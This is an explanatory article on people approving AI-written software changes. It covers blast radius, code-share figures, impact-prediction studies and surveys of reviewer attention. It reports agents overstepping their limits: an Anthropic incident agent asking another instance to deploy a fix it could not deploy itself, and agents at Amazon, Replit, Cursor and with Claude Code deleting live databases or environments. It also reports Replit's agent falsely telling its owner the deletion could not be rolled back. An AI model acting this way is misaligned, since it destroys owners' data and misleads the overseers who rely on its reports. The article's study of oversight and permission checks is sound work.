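# Human approval of AI-authored software changes

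## What is being approved, and what is a blast radius?

Human approval of AI-authored software changes means that a person decides whether a change written by an AI model may reach a live system. A change is any edit to code, configuration, infrastructure or stored data that can affect how a live system behaves. Its author is usually an agent, an AI model that carries out multi-step software work with tools such as a shell, a code repository or a cloud account. The change's owner is the person who has the authority to let it go live and who answers for the result. Programmers reviewed one another's changes long before agents existed, but agents now write most of the code at several companies, and those companies say their engineers spend more of the day directing and reviewing work than typing code.

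### From request to users

In a hypothetical case, a team asks an agent to tidy up its database. The agent finds a column that looks unused, since nothing in the team's own code refers to it, and writes a 12-line change to remove it.

Kumari writes in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that newer agents take an instruction, edit several files, run tests and submit the result for review, whereas earlier assistants mostly suggested lines or completed functions. The agent submits its edit as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edit into the shared code, with a description, test results and reviewers' comments attached. Reviewers normally look at the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes.

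Submitting the code also starts automated checks, which programmers call continuous integration. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* lists some common ones: a search for leftover to-do notes, a formatting check, and tests of whether the new code breaks the application or the programs and services connected to it. In the invented case, every test passes. This is some evidence that the code works, but tests only catch problems that somebody thought to test for.

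A person or another agent, not necessarily the owner, then reviews the change. A refusal at this stage is often temporary. Li et al. (2026) give an example from GitHub, the largest host of shared code, in which GitHub's Copilot agent opened a pull request, a human reviewer commented on it, and the agent addressed the comment in a follow-up edit. Teams merge most proposals fairly quickly. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual report, teams merged 90% of pull requests with detected agent involvement within two weeks in September 2026, compared with about 86% of other pull requests. In February, the share for pull requests with detected agent involvement was 83%, lower than the share for the others.

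Three steps follow approval, and people tend to conflate them. Merging adds the code to the shared codebase, deployment starts it running on live machines, and release makes it available to users. A team can merge on Monday, deploy on Tuesday with the new feature switched off, and release it to a few users on Wednesday (releasing in stages is itself a safeguard). The steps can also happen almost together. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company, which makes customer-service software, takes an average of 12 minutes to get merged code running in production. With a gap that short, whoever approves the pull request is in practice also approving the deployment.

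Deleting the database column has no release step, because nobody can put a deletion behind a switch. Once the 12 lines run against the live database, the column is gone for everything that reads it.

A person can say no at several points along this path, the earliest being before any code exists. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a check at this stage in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, reviews a project's design document for security problems, and if it rates the risk low enough, the project's own team may approve the project. Later, a person can refuse a command while the agent works, send the pull request back, keep a merged change from being deployed, or leave a deployed feature switched off. Once users have the change, refusing it means undoing it. Intercom expects the engineer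 who ships a change to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back, which means returning the live machines to the earlier version. How much a rollback helps depends on what the change did while it was live.

### Approving code and approving an action

One of those refusals concerns action approval, which is permission for an agent to run a command or use a resource while it works. It differs in kind from the rest because an action takes effect immediately and is over, while code takes effect later, perhaps millions of times, on machines and data that the agent never touched while writing it.

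Approving an agent's action and approving its code change are separate decisions. Letting the agent run the test suite does not give it permission to delete a column, and approving the 12-line diff does not give it permission to log in to the live database and carry out the deletion itself. The distinction matters most when the agent already has a password for that database, because it can then remove the column with a single command, without a diff, pull request or automated test. A person can stop it only by refusing the request to run the command, if the agent's setup requires such a request.

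Clinton reports an incident at Anthropic that shows the opposite gap. When an alert fires there, an agent reads the logs, looks for the cause, writes up the incident and sometimes writes a fix. Anthropic gave this agent permission only to create documents, post in company channels and read production logs. It could not deploy anything. After a model upgrade, the agent sent an unprompted Slack message asking another Claude instance, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the attempt.

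The agent had permission to post in channels, so checking its actions one at a time would have revealed little wrong. A check on the code caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that a company should limit an agent's access and actions, including its access to other agents, rather than rely on the model's instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. This is a company's account of its own near miss, and Clinton does not say whether the fix would have done any harm.

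### Blast radius

The column in the invented case was still in use. Another team runs a finance export at the end of each month that reads the column directly from the database, without going through the first team's code. The month closes tomorrow, and restoring the deleted data takes six hours.

An approver can't see this in the 12 lines. To judge how much care a change deserves, they have to look beyond the diff and consider what engineers call the blast radius, which is everything the change could harm if it is wrong. The blast radius has four parts.

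- Extent is who and what the change could reach. Here that means the finance export and the people who need its numbers, who had no part in the change.

- Severity is how badly they would fare. An export that asks for the column by name will stop with an error. One that copies whatever columns it finds may run to the end and produce a file with a gap in it, which is arguably worse, because somebody may close the books on that file.

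- Time until noticed is how long the harm can go on before anyone sees it. The deletion might run this afternoon, and everything the first team watches would look normal until the export runs tomorrow.

- Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm, how fast and how completely. Reverting the merged change puts the old code back within minutes, but the most that code can do is recreate the column empty. The values have to come from a backup, and that is where the six hours go.

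How long the harm lasts depends on how soon someone notices it and how long it takes to reverse. If the export fails at 9 a.m. and someone sees it at once, the data is back by 3 p.m. and finance may still close on time. If nobody looks until 6 p.m., the restoration runs to midnight. One part of the blast radius can also make another worse. If some process was still writing to the column when it was deleted, a backup holds only what existed at that moment, so each day of delay loses more records that no backup can restore.

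Passing tests are evidence that an error is less likely, but they don't change the blast radius, because likelihood is not one of its four factors. A team that is 99% sure the column is unused would still face a missed month-end if it is wrong. Approvers need to estimate both likelihood and blast radius, and they can easily let a good answer on one substitute for an answer on the other.

Security engineers often use "blast radius" more narrowly, to mean what a compromised or misbehaving agent could reach. Clinton uses it this way when he describes how Anthropic has its developers code on remote machines that can send traffic only to approved destinations. If an agent there follows a malicious instruction hidden in something it reads, it can send data only to those destinations. Such limits are useful, but they apply only to the agent while it works. A tightly confined agent can still write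 a change with a very large blast radius, because once its code is merged and deployed, that code runs with the permissions of the system it has joined and can affect whatever depends on that system.

The size of a diff is a poor guide to its blast radius. When Intercom tested its reviewing agent on old pull requests, the agent flagged a one-line change to on-screen text. The engineers initially thought the agent was wrong, but the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the codebase. Intercom thinks no human reviewer would realistically have spotted this without having worked on that rule very recently. Intercom does not report that the change harmed any customer, so the case is evidence only that an edit can have effects far from the lines it changes. A very large diff can also leave a live system's behavior unchanged, for example if it only corrects spelling in the comments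 of a thousand files.

Size does matter for other reasons. Intercom's reviewing agent does not approve large pull requests, on the grounds that small changes are easier to review, test, understand and roll back. That seems right for most code, but the argument concerns the chance of missing an error and the ease of reverting code. The column deletion is a very small change that is hard to undo, and a company that sent only large diffs to a person would approve it without human review.

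### How much of the code agents write

The number of such decisions is hard to estimate because nearly all the figures come from companies describing themselves, and those companies count different things.

Clinton put Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic at about 80% in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company gave a figure of a little over 80% for May, up from low single digits in February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, said Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or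 a set of edits, and does not say how much of the code reached production without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The rise from 80% to 90% may reflect growth, a different unit, or both. Anthropic also sells the coding agent, which is another reason to treat its figures with caution.

Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code as of April 2026. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) compares this with 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing this code as approved by engineers, but it is unclear from his wording what the engineers did before approving it. Intercom counts pull requests instead. Agents drive over 93% of them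 in its two main codebases, and over 19% go through with no human reviewer.

Agents' share of pull requests can differ greatly from their share of the code. If agents open nine pull requests of 10 lines each and a person opens one of 910 lines, agents account for 90% of the pull requests but 9% of the lines. If the sizes were swapped, agents' share of the lines would be larger than their share of the pull requests. So Intercom's 93% does not show that its agents do more of the work than Google's.

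The average share of code written by AI also depends on whose work is counted. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's Claude Code product, said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code (Nolan, 2026), but that figure covers only one engineer. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed earlier that models were writing 90% of the code there, he added that this was true on many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the company-wide average at the time closer to 50% of merged lines.

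Counts from outside the AI companies are lower and no easier to compare. GitHub found that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026). Amplifying (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests and found visible signs of an agent on 17.8%. The two figures need not conflict, because GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories, while Amplifying could count only agents that leave a public mark. No one has measured the share for the industry as a whole. The closest estimate may be from a Sonar survey, in which respondents guessed that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

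Even so, the direction is clear enough. At Anthropic, Google and Intercom, agents now produce most of the changes that someone has to decide on. None of these counts weights changes by the damage they could do. In GitHub's September tally, the column deletion would be one agent-drafted pull request among 110 million.

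## What can a model not see about the effects of its change?

The agent that deleted the database column had searched all of its own team's code. It missed the finance export because another team ran it, and it missed the month-end because no code mentioned it. Both were probably written down, in the other team's files and an accountant's calendar, and someone could have given the agent access to them. More access would not have helped if the export had been recorded only in the memory of the person who runs it.

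The claim that people see consequences a model cannot covers two situations with different remedies. Either the relevant fact is on record but the agent lacks access to it, or nobody has written it down and a person has to supply it. A few of the incidents described below fit neither situation, because the agent had the fact and went ahead anyway.

### Facts that lie outside the code

A model can't tell from code alone what state a running system is in, such as how many customers are connected, how full the disks are, or which of two near-identical databases holds real orders. An agent with access to the monitoring data and logs can look up most of what an engineer could, but neither can observe future traffic. Intercom reports that most of its largest outages came from infrastructure faults, unexpected patterns of customer use, or failures at other companies, and that no review of pull requests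 would have caught them.

Systems also have users that don't appear in any code. An analyst may have connected a spreadsheet to the table that the finance export uses, or a partner company may depend on a web page that the team believes nobody visits. Access logs reveal some of these users, but a 14-day log won't include an export that last ran 29 days ago, and someone who copies a figure off a screen by hand may leave no usable trace. Engineers sometimes switch something off briefly to see who complains, which is sensible only if they can easily switch it back on.

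Access to outdated documents can leave an agent worse off than no access. For example, the company wiki's page on how to restart a service may describe the service as it was two years ago. The agent can often check technical details against the live system, but if a page records an agreement between two teams, there may be nothing to check it against except the memory of the people who made it.

A model can more easily learn whether a change comes at a bad time. Freezes (periods when a company forbids changes), month-ends and product launches usually appear in a calendar or a chat channel, so giving the model access to these would solve most of the problem. It could still miss requests made only aloud, such as a manager asking people to leave the billing system alone this week because the auditors are in.

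Some promises to customers are written down, but often in a sales or legal system that coding agents cannot open. For example, a contract might promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time in any month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. An agent that had this figure could work out that a six-hour restoration would break the contract. Other promises are never written down, so an agent would have no way to know if the head of sales had told the same customer by phone that an old feature would stay until spring.

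More access helps an agent least in judging how much loss the organisation will accept. Some companies set a figure the agent can read, such as an allowance of downtime per quarter, but most decisions come without one. For example, an agent can't look up whether a tidier database is worth a 1% chance of a late month-end until somebody with authority over both has decided.

### Tests of how well models predict side effects

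Researchers have mostly tested models on recorded effects, which are the easier part of the problem. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) studied only effects within the code itself in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*. They took 40 past commits (saved sets of edits) from 14 open-source Java projects. Two of the researchers worked out by hand which edit had caused the others, and found 192 pairs in which one change led to another. In one commit, a programmer replaced an ordinary counter with a type that has to be created before use, so the code that sets up the object had to change too.

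OpenAI's GPT-5 received the name of the edit that started each commit and a link to the code as it stood beforehand. It had to list everything else that would need to change. Such a list can go wrong by including parts that need no change or by leaving out parts that do, and the F1 score penalises both. It combines precision, the share of the model's list that is right, with recall, the share of the true list that the model found:

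F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If five parts need to change and the model names four, of which one is right, precision is 0.25, recall is 0.20 and F1 is 0.22.

GPT-5's median score was 0, so it correctly named no affected part on at least half of the commits. The top quarter of its scores started at 0.22, about the level of the example above. When Stengg and colleagues also gave the model the diff of the original edit, the top quarter started at 0.40, but the median stayed at 0. The smaller GPT-5-mini did worse with or without the diff.

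These are poor results for a model that could read the code, though the test was harsh in some ways. An answer counted only if it matched the full name of the affected part exactly. The models had to browse the code through web search, whereas a coding agent normally has the files and can compile them and run tests, which would expose some of the misses. In the version with diffs, GPT-5-mini did not open any folder of the code for 22 of the 40 commits, so it missed some effects because it did not look. No humans took the test, and the people who wrote the answer key could see the finished commits, so the test does not show that an engineer would have scored higher.

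A larger study, *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026), labelled 1,931 changed parts of code from 263 commits in 22 Java projects. A conventional program first traced references through the code to list what a change might affect, and a model then refined the list. With a single prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method reached an F1 of 22.4% when full names had to match and 27.0% on a looser match. A version that divided the work among three specialised agents did better. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so newer ones may well score higher.

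In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to the finance export, where effects spread through a live business system by rules the agent cannot see. They set up ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage staff accounts, equipment and support requests, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. Each workflow is an automatic sequence of steps that starts when some condition holds.

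In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. The first assignment brings the employee's total above three items, which triggers a hidden workflow that lowers the clearance by one level. Another workflow detects the lower clearance and removes equipment that requires a higher level. The agent receives only a message that each assignment succeeded.

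In 134 of the benchmark's 234 tasks, the model must predict either which action caused a change in the database or which changes an action will cause. The rest test whether it can notice broken constraints or complete long jobs without breaking them. Gupta and colleagues found that leading models consistently failed to predict the knock-on effects. Showing the agent a log of every change in the database raised its success rate on the long jobs up to sevenfold. This suggests that much of the failure came from missing information, though a sevenfold rise could mean going from only 2% to 14%. The team notes that companies often cannot give an agent such logs, because they are slow and costly to produce and require elevated permissions.

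Written background knowledge also helps. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) examines how changing one requirement, a statement of what a system must do, may force changes to others. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 85.7% of the affected requirements, while a person had to inspect only 3.0% of all requirements. Adding knowledge of the business area to the prompt raised the share found to 95.8%, cutting misses by about 70%, and raised the share to inspect to 3.4%. This task is easier than predicting an outage because everything the model had to find was already written down.

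However, background knowledge goes out of date. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that reads an enterprise system and builds a list of its business rules, each of which can be checked against the system. Organisations keep revising those rules, so the agent has to keep learning them. The paper also notes that existing benchmarks for enterprise agents measure whether an agent completes a task, not whether it has a correct picture of the system. A high score therefore does not show that an agent's changes are safe. The agent in the equipment example, for example, would have reported two successful assignments.

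### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or check prices. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous software deployment. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then reported that a briefing note for a meeting of the company's retail engineers described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

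Amazon disputes most of this. In a public statement, it said that only one of the outages under review involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirement for engineers who work with AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The accounts of the outages conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who takes an AI tool's advice and types the command himself has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. The accounts also cover different periods. Amazon was describing a few outages within one week, while the briefing note covered a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Roytburg also relays the newspaper's finding that someone removed the reference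 to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, which may have been done to correct an error or to avoid embarrassment.

The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile, because Amazon says the reports of it are false. Treadwell may have announced a rule that never took effect. Or Amazon may have tightened the checks on every change to its most important systems, without a rule specific to AI. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the second explanation some support, though neither is established. It cites internal documents that describe a temporary reset for about 335 systems behind ordering and payments, meant to add "controlled friction" to changes there.

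The wiki incident, which Amazon volunteered, bears most directly on what a model can't see. An AI tool gave an engineer advice based on an outdated wiki page. Somebody who worked on that system every day could have known the page was wrong, but the engineer evidently did not. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon has always had ordinary code review. Amazon's statement says that its systems let the mistake spread further than they should have, but not what the engineer changed or whether anyone reviewed it. Amazon regards the cause as user error, unrelated to AI, and a new colleague with the same wiki might have given the same advice. But the tool still presented its advice confidently, and giving it more documents of the same kind would not have helped.

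### The Kiro outage

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a smaller outage in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of an earlier Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

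Amazon blames a misconfigured role, meaning that whoever set it up granted too many permissions. It says the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon does not address in its rebuttal whether Kiro chose the deletion.

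No public account describes what Kiro could see. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a common way to repair a test system, since nobody is waiting to use it. Kiro's choice would make sense if it lacked information about live use, but that is a guess. The engineers could have known that customers relied on the tool. They could also have checked how much the role allowed, though apparently nobody did.

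AWS says Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts, according to Particle.news' summary of the coverage, *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*. Amazon required a second person's review for production access only after the outage. Amazon argues that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. That is correct about the permissions, but it doesn't settle whether a person who knew the affected tool had customers would have chosen deletion as the repair.

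The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper's sources linked to Amazon Q Developer, another of Amazon's coding tools. In its rebuttal, Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. The Financial Times reported a narrower denial from Amazon in March, that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

### Three deleted databases

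In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build applications by describing them. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without his approval, so missing information about timing does not explain the deletion.

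The freeze existed only as an instruction. Nothing in the software stopped an agent doing development work from reaching the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and began separating development from production. Lemkin and Masad agree on the main facts. The agent's own explanation, that it had panicked, is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason played any part in it.

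However, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion could not be rolled back. He later found that a rollback worked, and told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the answer. A person deciding how serious a mistake is may rely on the agent's account of the damage, which in this case was wrong on the most important point.

A case from February 2026 is better documented because the owner, Alexey Grigorev, published a timeline. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the platform that ran his online courses, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps its record of what it has built in a state file.

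Grigorev wanted to put a second website on the same setup as the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two apart, but he overruled it. He had just changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and started building everything again. He noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.

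Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file across and pointed Claude to it for comparison, but Claude replaced the current state file with it. Claude then proposed finishing the clean-up with Terraform's destroy command, saying this would be simpler than deleting items one at a time. That command removes everything the state file lists, which now included the live platform. Grigorev saw the proposal, thought it logical and let Claude run the command.

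Fortune (2026) blamed an error in how Grigorev had set up his new computer, which left the software unable to tell live systems from ones it could safely delete. That explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened after the agent had received the correct record of the live platform, including the production database. Better access gave it the means to do the damage. Grigorev knew that the archive described the live platform and that students were finishing a course on it, and he had a chance to refuse. He also teaches Terraform, as he says in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with the incident-management company Rootly. Nobody disputes his account, and he takes the blame. But his account fits badly with the idea that people supply the judgment that models lack, since the agent gave the more cautious advice about how much risk was worth $10 a month.

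Two months later, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, writes that one request to the hosting company, Railway, removed the database and its attached backups. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the agent was working on something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token covered the whole Railway account, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume.

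A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The interface for programs, which the agent used, had no such delay, though Railway has since added one. Abdelwahab argues that agents have "no real sense of blast radius" and may not register that a volume keeps a business running, whereas a person knows what "production" means. That knowledge may not be enough, since Grigorev had it too. Railway also has an interest in emphasizing what agents lack, because its own interface carried out an irreversible deletion without a second step and, by its own admission, its procedure for issuing tokens made it easiest to create one with more access than the work required.

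All three owners got their data back, and in each case somebody had misjudged whether they could. Replit's agent was wrong about whether a rollback would work. Grigorev had counted on automatic backups, but they disappeared along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover PocketOS's data. Whether a deletion is reversible can depend on the hosting company's internal arrangements, which neither the agent nor the customer can inspect. In those cases, the only way to know is to test a restoration beforehand, as Grigorev now does every night.

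Five incidents can't show how often agents make such mistakes, or whether people with the same permissions make fewer. They also provide little evidence about some of the missing facts described earlier, since none happened because an agent didn't know about a promise to a customer or about a user who wasn't recorded in any code. Harm of that kind may be rare, or it may not be noticeable enough to make the news.

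### Effects that review agents found

Several companies, by contrast, report that an agent noticed an effect people had missed. Intercom's reviewing agent, which caught the one-line text change that contradicted a rule elsewhere, follows the path the program would take through the rest of the code. Intercom says people rarely had time to do this even when they wanted to.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar case, in which one of the company's engineers proposed a routine-looking one-line change to a live service. Anthropic uses a tool called Code Review, which has several agents examine a pull request and check one another's findings, then posts the result for a person to read. The tool marked the change as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step that checks who a user is. The engineer fixed it before merging and later said they would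 not have caught the problem alone.

Anthropic also gives figures for the tool:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with substantive review comments, before and after | 16%, then 54% |
| Pull requests over 1,000 lines in which it finds something | 84%, with 7.5 issues on average |
| Pull requests under 50 lines in which it finds something | 31%, with 0.5 issues on average |
| Findings that engineers mark as incorrect | under 1% |
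| Average time per review | about 20 minutes |
| Average cost per review | $15–25 |

Anthropic sells this tool, and nobody outside the company has checked the numbers. The figure of under 1% counts only findings that engineers marked as incorrect, so it leaves out any wrong findings they ignored. None of the figures measures how many problems the tool missed. Clinton comes closer to that with his estimate that Anthropic's present automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and missed the rest.

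Even so, these cases are evidence that models can see some consequences of a change. The authentication failure and the contradictory text were both some distance from the diff, and the agents looked beyond it to find them. On a change to the storage software TrueNAS, the same tool found an older bug in nearby code that was silently wiping stored encryption keys. But all of these effects could be discovered from the code, where patience is a large advantage, and none required the agent to know about a month-end or a phone call.

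Anthropic has tried to give a model information from outside the code. It connected the Claude system that reviews project designs for security problems to an internal index of company policies, past decisions and related systems. Clinton reports that the index supplied information missing from the design documents, and he draws the general lesson that agents need this kind of context. He does not say how often the index changed a verdict. The index can contain only what people at Anthropic have written down, whether in chat threads or formal documents, and somebody has to keep it current. Clinton warns that the company's checks get worse if the instructions its agents rely on become outdated, which is roughly what happened with Amazon's wiki.

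## Do human approvers see what the model misses?

The agent in the invented case knew nothing about the month-end, so a person would have had to supply that fact. An approver can do this only if they examine the change, understand what it does, and know about whatever it would break. Suppose, for illustration, that an approver properly examines 60% of changes, understands 70% of those, and knows about the affected system in 20% of the cases they understand. They would catch 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 8%, of the harmful effects that agents missed. In practice the conditions are linked, since people who know a system also find its code easier to read. But a low rate on any one condition keeps the share caught low, even if the other rates are high. Researchers have so far measured approvers' attention much better than their knowledge.

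### Do approvers look?

Someone who works with an agent has to check both the code it produces and the commands it asks to run. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how closely they check each. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. Of those, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

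Across the survey's seven types of action, the share of developers who often gave approval without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to let destructive commands or changes to production settings through unexamined. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

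These figures don't describe developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers, mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, and nearly two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded 251 because the person had finished suspiciously fast, which may have removed some honest answers. The figures also rely on respondents' descriptions of their own habits. The 61% is not a rate of mistakes, because approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible.

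Usage data show a similar pattern, though they come from a company with a product to promote. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because if only three requests in 100 deserved refusal, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. A more informative figure is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Plans are written in ordinary language, and users can compare them with what they wanted.

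Many requests never reach a person. Anthropic says that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed, which can be a good use of attention. But part of the increase is probably because users who no longer receive requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Watching also offers little protection against damage that happens quickly, such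 as a command that deletes a database in a second.

Anthropic also tested approvers' attention directly, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and did not know which behavior Anthropic was studying. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a model instead of a person checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

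Testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, about 5%. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, assuming that people would have behaved the same with the check in place. If the model had passed on only the doubtful cases, the testers would have seen far fewer requests and might have read them properly.

The test was unfavorable to people in other ways. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and no special knowledge of what a command might affect. Each tester was shown one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode stopped harmless commands in the test. Even so, the commands were clearly dangerous,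 and testers only had to read them to see that.

Anthropic also found a gap in real use. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may prefer manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

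It is harder to tell whether people look at finished code, because reading leaves no trace. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular public projects on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from agents, and 16% had visible human participation. A change that a maintainer read and approved without comment would count as having no review, so the share that people looked at is higher than 16%, by an unknown amount.

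People seem no more likely to neglect agents' work than other people's. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. A person can tell an agent to fix a failing test without reading the code. Duma and colleagues classed most of the remaining comments as human review, but that class includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so it also overstates how much people examined the changes.

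Some evidence, however, suggests that reviewers don't simply approve AI-generated code without scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewers may have been stricter with the AI-generated code, or it may have needed more correction.

### Do they understand what they read?

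A person can read every line of a change without understanding it. This problem is much older than coding agents. Wu and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird, who found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes they reviewed. Back then, a reviewer could at least ask the author what a line was for and expect the author to know.

Half of the developers in the Wu survey said they sometimes accept agent-written code that they only partly understand, because rewriting it would take too long. 51% said it was hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

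Reviewers nonetheless say that they hold AI-written code to a higher standard. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, put matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests to 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least 10 AI-written ones. About 65% started out with less trust in the AI-written kind, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving it. The largest differences concerned what that evidence was and what they did without it:

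| What reviewers reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block the change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve in that situation, with a note of the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Rewrite some of the logic as a way of checking it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

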